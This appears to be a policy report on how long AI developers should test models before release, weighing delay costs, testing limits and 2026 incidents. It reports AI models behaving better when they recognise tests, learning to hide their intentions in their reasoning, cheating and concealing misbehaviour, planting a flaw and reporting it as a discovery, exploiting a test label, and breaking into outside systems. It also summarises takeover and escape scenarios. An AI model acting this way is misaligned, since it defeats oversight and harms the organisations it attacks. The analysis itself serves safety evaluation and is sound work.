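A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. OpenAI describes its capability results as "a lower bound", because better prompts, longer runs or more training could reveal more capability. Its experts gave GPT-6 Astra a web browser to attack, along with the source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents. Testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure, because the model first broke in after 29 hours. The version it broke into lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so the experts asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

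Refusals can also hide an ability. On 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Many of the answers marked wrong were refusals. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to be cautious, the score rose to 90%, above the warning level. Testers can avoid this problem by testing a version without refusal training, which OpenAI gave to some outside evaluators.

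Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who can also see a model's internal workings and train it further are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. More time also reduces that risk, because evaluators can fix faulty tests and run them again.

Human users also vary. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, and everyone had only four hours of training in using AI. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, but a determined group could practise for much longer or recruit someone who knew which answers to distrust. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

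Even thorough testing may cover a different version of a model from the one people end up using, because developers keep adding tools. Memory-management software alone sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. CFG's Janků notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both found that such additions can give a model new abilities in deception and cyberattack. He adds that a model that keeps learning while people use it could come to differ from the version testers examined. In late September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the model's system card with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

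Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that testing AI agents separately cannot always predict how a group of them will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. Testers would have to try groups of different sizes, which multiplies the work.

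Safeguards can change at the last minute too. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK institute found a problem with the model's protections against misuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

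Finally, models may recognise a test and behave better in it than they would in ordinary use.

### How large a safety margin must be

Test results do not expire for the model that testers examined, so long as nobody changes it. They go out of date as a guide to the company's newest model, because training continues while the tests run. The gap depends on how long the tests take and how fast capability grows:

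growth during testing = 2^(length of testing ÷ doubling time)

If AI capability doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for software tasks, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.75) during three months of testing and about 2.8 (2^1.5) during six.

| Time since testing began | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
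| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 16 times |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours. A company whose tests take three months must act when the tested model reaches about 24 hours (40 divided by 1.7), because its newest model could be at 40 by the time it has the result. If the company starts each round of tests only when the last one ends, its latest result will describe a model that is up to six months old, so it must act at about 14 hours.

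Measurement error calls for lowering the threshold further. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, but considered anything from 75 to 350 minutes plausible. The top of that range is 2.2 times the estimate, so a company that wanted to allow for an error of that size would have to lower its threshold from 14 hours to about six and a half.

All this covers only the growth the company expects. If a new training method delivers a year's progress at once, the time horizon rises eightfold on top of the usual growth. A company with three-month tests would then need a margin of about 13 and a threshold of about three hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had nearly reached three hours, and METR considered it a low-risk improvement on earlier models. With a margin that wide, the company would have been preparing to halt over models that did no such harm. Companies will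 be reluctant to adopt margins like that, but a smaller margin can fail when a jump arrives.

METR's assessment of GPT-5 included a margin for later models. It concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating independently. It then checked this conclusion against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that the model was on trend, with no changes in design or training that mattered for those risks. Such a conclusion can save months of repeated testing, but it doesn't cover a model that is well above the trend. This is a strong reason to delay release after a jump, because the developer can no longer use the earlier conclusion to justify moving quickly.

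The calculation is less certain outside software. Nobody has shown that models' usefulness in a biology laboratory doubles every four months, and a company that used that figure for biology could set its threshold much too high or too low.

### Ways to test faster

The easiest way for developers to save time is to build tests before a model is ready. OpenAI began replacing two of its biology tests before it started testing GPT-6 Astra. Some of the new tests use unpublished results from experiments that other scientists had already done. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function, and testers compare the predictions with the measurements. The slow laboratory work is finished before the model exists, and the model cannot have memorised the results because nobody had published them. Astra scored 0.40 on this test, below the provisional warning level of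 0.60. OpenAI says it found such levels difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Evaluators can also base tests on earlier failures. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built evaluations from weaknesses that testers had found in earlier versions of the model. The UK institute designed a new test for Astra after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. In simulations where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Evaluators can develop these tests quickly because someone has already seen the danger, so the tests are least useful against an ability that no model has shown before.

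Laboratory trials could become somewhat faster too. Hong and colleagues learned more from the 22 intermediate steps than from the handful of people who finished, which suggests that a shorter study tracking partial progress could still be informative. A permanent laboratory could also enrol new volunteers whenever a stronger model appeared, instead of spending months on preparation each time. Even with both changes, trials would still have to wait for cells to grow.

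Testers can begin before training ends by examining checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release and shared preliminary results six days before release. OpenAI could also see during Astra's reinforcement learning that the model was getting better at controlling the wording of its own reasoning, a skill that could help it hide its intentions. A company that notices such a change during training can stop the training or investigate while it continues.

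The drawback of testing a checkpoint is that the finished model may differ from it. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test checkpoints and then release a different model, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. A company can address this by running most tests on a checkpoint and repeating the most important ones on the finished model. For GPT-5.5, outside testers did not repeat their safeguard tests on the finished model.

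Automation saves the most time when the work happens entirely on a computer. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 employee coding tasks by having both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new final response to each past conversation. Another model imitated the tools they called, and an automated monitor looked for misbehaviour. A person spending ten minutes on each response would have needed about nine years of full-time work.

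OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the genuine conversation out of pairs. Sol wrongly picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the imitation was good but not perfect. But the method replaces only the final response in each conversation, which makes it less suited to finding problems that build up over many hours of work.

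People still need to check automated scores. In one biology test, since retired by OpenAI, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because the label "single_true" appeared in the test's settings. OpenAI discovered this in the transcripts. A team that looked only at the scores might have overestimated the model's grasp of biology.

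More people can examine a model at the same time if the developer gives them early access. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 on real work before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Such partners can find failures in everyday use, but few of them test whether the model could help someone build weapons.

Specialist evaluators would gain more from standing access, which would let them examine a company's models and records without negotiating again before each release. They could follow a model through training and have their tests running when a jump appears. Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the size of the change. For a significant jump, evaluators would see some of the model's internal workings and substantial information about how the company built it. For a larger jump, they would get full access, including the ability to train the model further.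 The proposal is based on existing research and discussions with experts, not on a trial that measured how much time it would save.

Evaluators with wider access could leak commercial secrets or details of how to defeat a model's safeguards, and a company's staff must spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think these problems would be manageable with temporary accounts, activity logs and a dedicated contact person, which other industries already use for audits.

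An evaluator who arrives shortly before release cannot assess some dangers. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because a company that notices such things would probably notice something worse. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer problems, because that model might have learned to hide them. METR says evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model has fewer problems or is hiding them. They also need to be free to publish what they find. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that drew on confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions.

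## Weighing the cost of delay against what tests may reveal

Further testing justifies a delay when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the good that people lose by waiting. For a single release, a developer can write that comparison as a rule. It should wait *t* months if

*p* × *d* × (1 − *q*) × *L* > *b* × *t* + *c*

- *p* is the chance that the model has a severe hazard nobody has found.
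- *d* is the chance that testing finds the hazard during the wait and the developer fixes it.
- *q* is the chance that a rival causes the same harm in the meantime, so that the developer's caution saves nobody.
- *L* is the loss if the hazard does its damage.
- *b* is the benefit that each month of waiting postpones.
- *c* is the fixed cost of waiting, such as broken contracts and idle staff.

The losses and benefits are those of everyone affected, not only the company, and must be in the same unit, such as dollars, lives or years of life.

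### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is considering holding a model back for three months. Each month of delay postpones $2 billion of benefits and the fixed cost is $1 billion, so waiting costs $7 billion. A severe hazard would do $500 billion of damage. If the model has one, testers have a 40% chance of finding it in time to fix it, and a rival has a 25% chance of causing the same harm first.

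Waiting then prevents an expected harm of *p* × 0.4 × 0.75 × $500 billion, or $150 billion × *p*. This equals the $7 billion cost of waiting when *p* is 7 ÷ 150, about 4.7%. A developer who thinks a hidden hazard is more likely than that should wait.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *q* | Months | Harm prevented | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine upgrade | 2% | 40% | 25% | 3 | $3bn | $7bn | Release |
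| Jump, existing tests fit | 8% | 40% | 25% | 3 | $12bn | $7bn | Wait |
| Jump, existing tests do not fit | 8% | 10% | 25% | 3 | $3bn | $7bn | Release |
| Jump, new tests take six months | 8% | 40% | 50% | 6 | $8bn | $13bn | Release |

A capability jump raises *p*, because a model with unforeseen abilities is more likely to have a dangerous one that nobody has checked. But it may also lower *d*, because testers built their tests for the abilities they expected. If *d* falls to 10%, the break-even *p* rises to about 19%. Building better tests restores *d* but takes longer, which raises the cost of delay and gives rivals more time to catch up. An unexpected jump is therefore not enough to settle whether to wait.

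The rule can favor releasing a model because nobody can test it properly, even though that makes the model no safer, because it compares only releasing now with releasing after *t* months. A limited release is often better than either. If it gives chosen users three quarters of the benefit immediately, each month of waiting postpones only $0.5 billion, bringing the total cost to $2.5 billion for three months and $4 billion for six. Waiting before a general release is then the better choice in every row, though only narrowly where the expected harm prevented is $3 billion. This assumes that the chosen users neither trigger the hazard nor leak the model.

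The answer also depends heavily on *L*. If the hazard were an engineered pandemic that did ten times as much damage, $5 trillion, waiting would be the better choice in all four rows even without a limited release. People who disagree about waiting may agree about the tests and the rivals but have very different disasters in mind.

The rule shows whether a particular wait is worthwhile, but not how long the best wait would be, which depends on how quickly testing becomes less productive. Suppose *p* is 8% and testers find and fix half of any remaining hazards every two months. The first two months of testing prevent $15 billion of expected harm, the next two $7.5 billion and the two after that $3.75 billion. Each two months of delay costs $4 billion, so the developer should stop waiting after four months, or sooner if rivals are catching up.

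Tests can also raise false alarms. If they flagged one safe model in ten, and each false alarm delayed deployment by three months, the expected cost would rise by about $0.6 billion. That increase is small here, but it would be large for a developer whose tests flagged half of its safe models.

Nobody can measure *p* for a hazard that hasn't been identified. The break-even value is still useful, because people who can't agree on a figure can sometimes agree that the chance is well above or well below 5%.

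### The value of waiting before an irreversible act

An AI developer that waits can decide again when it knows more, but it loses that choice once it does something irreversible. Economists have worked out what the choice is worth. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher found a stronger case for postponing permanent land development when information about its consequences will arrive with time. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The OECD defines the extra value of waiting, known as quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

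Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the reasoning with two periods. An owner who develops at once makes a known gain in the first period and takes whatever the second one brings, good or bad. An owner who waits gives up the first gain but learns the outcome before deciding, and develops only if the news is good. Both owners get the later benefits if things turn out well, so those benefits drop out of the comparison. The owner should develop at once only if

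gain from acting early > chance of a bad outcome × loss if it is bad

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publishing three months early is worth $3 billion, and that the published model has a 90% chance of doing $40 billion of good and a 10% chance of having a hazard that does $100 billion of damage.

- If the developer publishes now, the expected value is 3 + 36 − 10, or $29 billion.
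- If it waits but learns nothing, the expected value is 36 − 10, or $26 billion.
- If it waits and learns which case it is in, it publishes only a safe model, and the expected value is $36 billion.

If a developer ignores what it could learn by waiting, it values waiting at $26 billion and publishing now at $29 billion, so it publishes. Taking learning into account raises the value of waiting to $36 billion, so the developer waits. The $10 billion difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it is the quasi-option value. Other benefits can outweigh it. If publishing early were worth $12 billion, the developer should publish despite the risk. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible act.

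The answer changes if the company hosts the model on its own machines, because it can then withdraw the model when the hazard appears. If that limits the damage to $20 billion and the odds stay the same, releasing now is worth 3 + 36 − 2, or $37 billion, slightly more than waiting.

Withdrawing a model helps only if it happens in time. In this example, waiting is better again once the damage done before withdrawal exceeds $30 billion. Once a hosted model gives someone a usable pathogen design, that hazard is as irreversible as if the weights had been published. Bad legal advice from a hosted model is easier to remedy because the company can correct it and compensate the people it misled.

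These examples make waiting look better than it often is because they assume that three months of testing reveals everything and that delayed benefits can be recovered. The tests may miss the hazard, and, as the OECD points out, the loss of benefits can also be irreversible, as it is for patients who die waiting.

The precautionary principle is a looser way of reasoning about the same problem. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone introducing a technology to show first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm. For example, releasing a model that finds software flaws could arm attackers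 and withholding it could leave hospitals exposed, so a developer required to rule out both harms could do neither. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning avoids this problem because it supports delay only when the developer expects to learn enough to outweigh what is lost by waiting.

### When learning requires use

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that can be gathered without developing the land from information that comes only from developing it. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. An oil company probably has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. When learning depends on development, the case for some development grows stronger. How much development is justified depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

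Economists disagree about how quickly to adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose industries can switch to a powerful new technology while society learns about its risks. They find that industries should adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

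That result sounds paradoxical, since a technology that improves faster also offers more. A plausible explanation is that waiting a year forfeits only what the technology could have produced that year, while adopting it too early exposes people to the damage it could do later, when it is much more powerful and harder to give up. Faster growth increases that later damage much more than it increases this year's lost output. The argument applies better to a jump that starts a faster trend than to a single leap, which also increases the immediate loss from waiting.

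Acemoglu and Lensman also explain why companies may adopt a technology too soon. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. In the decision rule, such a company would count all of its own lost revenue in *b* but only part of the public's loss in *L*. The economists find that regulating every industry the same way helps but generally doesn't fully correct the problem. A government might therefore do better to let some uses of a model start earlier than others.

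In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans considers regulators who learn about harms mainly by watching people use AI. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because regulators discover harms sooner and can respond to them. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if people can stop using the technology when it proves harmful.

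Gans also warns that uncertainty about regulation can discourage innovation. He cites Galasso and Luo, who found in 2022 that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product-liability law became possible. Liability can therefore hold products back too, which is a problem for Sacks and Huang, who would rely on it instead of government approval.

The two models suit different hazards. Gans's reasoning applies to how a chatbot will change the way millions of students learn, because laboratory tests can't reveal this and schools can change course if the results are bad. But a company can test whether an AI model helps people attack power stations without giving it to attackers, and it would be foolish to wait for a successful attack to find out. Most AI models present both kinds of hazard. After a jump in capability, a limited release shows some of the effects that appear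 only in use, while the developer keeps the option of stopping.

All these models describe how a technology spreads through a whole economy over years. They show which assumptions favour delay, but a developer can't use them to decide whether to hold back one AI system for two months.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the best-known attempt to calculate how long to wait, though it concerns superintelligence rather than an ordinary release. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Carlsmith criticised this analysis for leaving out future generations, a stance philosophers call person-affecting.

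He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today can expect to live about another 40 years on average. If the launch went well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people longer expected lives whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

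Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. The best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. The speed of safety progress is *r*, which equals −ln(1 − *g*) if research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year. If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. It produces these waits:

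| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting is pointless, and if it is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch. Under the formula, people should launch once another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost to ordinary causes of death in that year. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, that point comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%. If it removes 50% a year, that point comes at about 3%.

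Bostrom checks whether other assumptions overturn the result. The waits get longer if years in the distant future are given less weight, or if people value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now. They usually get shorter if life after a successful launch would be much better, or if the worst off get priority, since old and sick people can't wait long. None of these changes makes very long delays the usual answer.

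He favours a short pause after developers have built the system but before they deploy it fully, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to be most productive then, because researchers could study the real system and perhaps use it to help with the work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year and slower progress afterwards. If two months of this work cut the risk of everyone dying from 20% to 15%, about 10 million people, or roughly 0.13% of those alive today, would die during the pause at the rate he cites of 170,000 deaths a day. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

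Someone who shares his assumptions about when research pays off could apply the same reasoning to a capability jump and delay deployment in the weeks just after the surprising model appears. But *b* and *L* are far smaller for today's releases than for his superintelligence, so his figures are not a sound basis for deciding how long a developer should hold back a coding model.

One version of Bostrom's model includes safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. A test takes place each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Bostrom finds that testing improves the expected outcome, either by allowing an earlier launch or by reducing the risk at launch.

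Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but little more. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. A single pass multiplies the odds that a system is the safer of the two by only about 1.1. Even if the risks stayed constant, it would take about six passes in a row to double the odds. Bostrom concludes that decision-makers should plan how to respond to test results instead of fixing a date, and that the tests are useful only if those in charge will act on the results.

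#### If future generations count

Bostrom treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 19% of people, as he acknowledges in a note. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues will think the risk of extinction is much worse, because the survivors of a partial catastrophe could still have descendants. He leaves that wider view for later work, but notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of human extinction.

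The best wait can be much longer if people care only about whether humanity survives. Ordinary deaths don't end the species, so the yearly risk of extinction from other causes replaces the formula's 2.5% yearly death rate. For a rough calculation, suppose that risk is 0.1%, an invented figure. If the initial risk from AI is 20% and research removes 10% of it a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 29 years. If research halves the risk each year, the wait rises from 2.6 years to about seven.

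In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. His worry about how people will use the paper is fair, though Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. On the other side, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the claim that AI needs a different framework from the one people apply to housing or medicine. Someone who gives future generations a little weight will arrive at a delay of between eight months and 29 years, and test results cannot determine where in that range.

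Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If hardware and algorithms kept improving while developers waited, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because the people in charge will usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and their successors may feel the same. He thinks a leading company that uses its lead to pause avoids many of these problems, since its pause ends when a rival catches up.

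### Rushed and slow drug approvals

Regulators have weighed early access against further review for thousands of medicines, so drug approval offers evidence from practice, whereas work on AI relies mostly on theoretical models. In the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

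Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The FDA found mistakes in their data. After Carpenter corrected them, 15% of the 88 deadline approvals later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or had to carry the FDA's strongest warning. The difference amounts to only about nine extra drugs, so it is uncertain, with a rough 95% range of two to 18 percentage points.

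Deadlines may not have caused the difference. Reviewers might take longest over the drugs that worry them most, in which case the riskiest drugs would reach the deadline however carefully the agency worked. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern around the world. Drug approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges have more serious side effects, including more deaths, and the most rushed drugs do particularly badly. This pattern is harder to explain by slow reviews of risky drugs, because a drug's risk doesn't depend on the date, although regulators may still choose which applications to hurry through.

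Slow review also does harm, but the harm is harder to count because nobody records which patients would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. If a drug saved a hypothetical 1,000 lives a year, reviewing it for 33 months instead of 19 would lead to almost 1,200 more deaths.

Shorter reviews could therefore do good on balance even if they lead a regulator to make worse decisions in the last days before a deadline. For an AI developer, the clearest warning is against promising a release date and then fitting the tests into the time left. Setting a fixed period for an open-ended search carries some of the same danger, unless the testers can extend it when they find something they don't understand.

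The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, so regulators can limit the damage by withdrawing it, but a model can help one customer harm millions of people who never used it. Drug reviewers also know which outcomes to look for and have months of trial data on them, while AI testers may not know what to look for after a capability jump and may not have months of data.

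Rivals matter less in medicine as well. A patent usually prevents another company from selling the same drug while regulators examine it, so *q* is close to zero. Finally, researchers could compare hundreds of approved drugs and count how many went wrong. Few AI models have made jumps that nobody forecast, and none has yet caused a catastrophe that would show how large *L* can be. An estimate of *p* for the next such model will therefore depend much more on judgement than a drug regulator's estimate does.

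## Whether to delay release, internal use or training

The rule for weighing a delay counts only the harm that begins when a company releases a model. But a model can also do harm while its developer trains it, tests it or uses it for research, and delaying the release doesn't prevent that. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the release may leave everyone worse off. The essay appeared in late June 2026 on a blog connected with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

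### How delaying only the release could backfire

The essay reduces an AI takeover to a cycle:

1. A company starts using a new model internally. The model can do AI research on its own, but the public has no access to it.
2. The company uses the model to develop a more capable one.
3. The company releases the more capable model. If that model has both the goal and the ability to take over, it does so. Otherwise the company puts it to work on research too, and the cycle starts again.

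The author argues that testing a model just before release is probably too late to prevent the catastrophe in the third step, because the released model's goals depend on the goals of the model that built it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional model called Agent-4 takes over all of a company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills everyone in 2030, when a safety test would be years too late.

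The author also doubts that people could simply refuse to release such a system. It might behave well enough in tests to seem safe, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. A company racing against rivals would badly want to sell it. The system might also escape, or someone might steal its weights and run it.

Each delay in release widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the models a company uses and those the public can use. People outside the company then have less time to understand what is coming, and whoever controls the internal models gains power over everyone else. The public also goes without tools that could help with safety research or with reaching agreements. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which is partly why nobody acts effectively. A limited release to researchers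 and policymakers would provide some of the benefits of a public release, but the author thinks most of them require a full release, which reveals what a model can do and makes far more people aware of it.

This argument combines two claims that support different policies. If the danger is that an internal model will shape its successors, releasing that model does not stop the company from using it for research. Early release helps only if outsiders learn something important from it and then change what the company does. One reader replied that the essay's real implication, as its subtitle suggests, was to delay development and internal deployment. Another guessed that a takeover was much more likely to start from an internally deployed model than from a released one. The essay says that a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company, but does not estimate how much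 more.

No AI has yet done all of a company's research, so the claim that goals pass from a model to its successor is a prediction. Even a model without goals of its own is a concern if it helps write training code and safety tests, because it can introduce errors that reviewers miss, as OpenAI has warned.

The author concedes that delaying the release of a dangerous model probably reduces the risk of misuse over weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because public use shows people what the risks are and lets more defenders prepare. In the longer term, the worst weapons may come from technologies that future superintelligence invents. If so, how well society has handled the arrival of AI will matter more than any particular defence, and delaying releases probably does harm.

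A company could instead keep its public models well behind the frontier permanently, so that defenders with early access always have better tools than attackers. The author thinks this might be the best strategy against misuse but doubts that companies have the discipline for it. Holding models back would cost them a great deal of revenue. If they later abandoned the strategy, the public would face a large jump in capability.

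The author's biggest worry about early release is that rivals will use the new model in their own research or train on its outputs, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's advantage. A developer can try to block such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do. But the essay's conclusion remains uncertain, because someone who thinks faster AI research is the main danger could accept most of the argument and still want to delay release.

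### Incidents before release

Within about two months in 2026, four leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates:

| Disclosed | Developer | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations that the company did not name |
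| 5 August | Meta | Broke into another company during a test by Irregular |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies in May |

The main harm reported was the intrusion itself. In late September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone onto US government websites, which Beaumont said they did without authorisation. CBS News reported that the information they accessed on two of the sites was already public. AI agents also tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, said the attempts resembled OpenAI's earlier incidents but did not confidently attribute them to the company.

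Delaying general release or internal use would not have prevented any of the four sets of break-ins, because they happened in the kind of test that a cautious company runs before its staff start using a model. At OpenAI and Meta, at least, the weak point was the barrier between the test and the internet. Meta blamed a configuration error that had given its model internet access. A developer that responds to a capability jump with more cybersecurity testing therefore adds to the danger unless it first makes sure the model can't leave the test.

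The incidents support the essay's claim that the danger begins before release. They give weaker support to its claim that early release helps, because they happened in cybersecurity tests, and customers using the models for ordinary work might never have seen the same behaviour. But the public did learn of the May break-ins late, as Google disclosed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Prompt disclosure would have informed the public sooner without anyone releasing a model.

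A count of known incidents also exaggerates the share of harm that happens before release. Companies can search complete records of their own tests, but they see only part of what customers do with a model's output. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. If each break-in came from a single run, the rate was one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that reviewed only 10,000 runs would have had about an 80% chance of finding nothing.

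### Delays from February to September 2026

Companies and the US government delayed different stages at different times:

| Model | What was on hold | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | 24 February to 9 June | 15 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Access for all users | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | General release | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |
| Unreleased OpenAI models | Some training | August | 2 weeks |
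| Unreleased Anthropic models | Some training | Summer | Several weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | General release | From 28 September | Nearly 2 months, until its successor |

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer delaying a release because of a capability jump. Anthropic's system card describes a larger leap than in most previous releases, with gains above the company's earlier trend. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic decided against general release largely because of this ability, although its safety policy did not require that decision. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of organisations that maintain important software.

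Anthropic also delayed internal use, but only by a day. The model had shown signs of unusual ability during training, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before letting most employees use a model as an agent. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments. For example, they tried to get the model to steal its own weights and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to its employees on 24 February.

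The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in which the model acted recklessly, nearly all of them involving early versions. The company concluded that it had not tested the model on enough long tasks and that the short review period had encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Clearly dishonest acts, such as planting a flaw in the software it was examining and then reporting it as a discovery, were also rare, appearing in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's responses. Testers would need at least 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing one.

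These findings complicate the case for delaying internal use. Anthropic found the worst behaviour by monitoring the model while employees used it for real work. If it had kept the model from them until testing was complete, the tests might have missed that behaviour. The AI Futures essay acknowledges that internal use can reveal misalignment, but its author would prefer companies to start with lower-stakes work than AI research. In a note, the author suggests that companies publicly release a model almost able to automate AI research before using it for that purpose. Anthropic instead used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it.

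Sources disagree about how long the delay lasted because they count to the release of different models. The AI Futures essay put it at four months "and counting" in late June, since Mythos Preview itself was still unavailable to the public. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, cites an October post in which Amodei said the company had held Mythos back from February to June. That count ends on 9 June, when the comparable Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and gives a delay of 15 weeks. If time horizons double every four months, those of models under development would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 in that time, so the gap between internal and public models can grow considerably during even one such delay.

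OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during those weeks. According to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 April that it would offer GPT-5.5 Cyber only to approved defenders, although Altman had criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos in much the same way.

#### The government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

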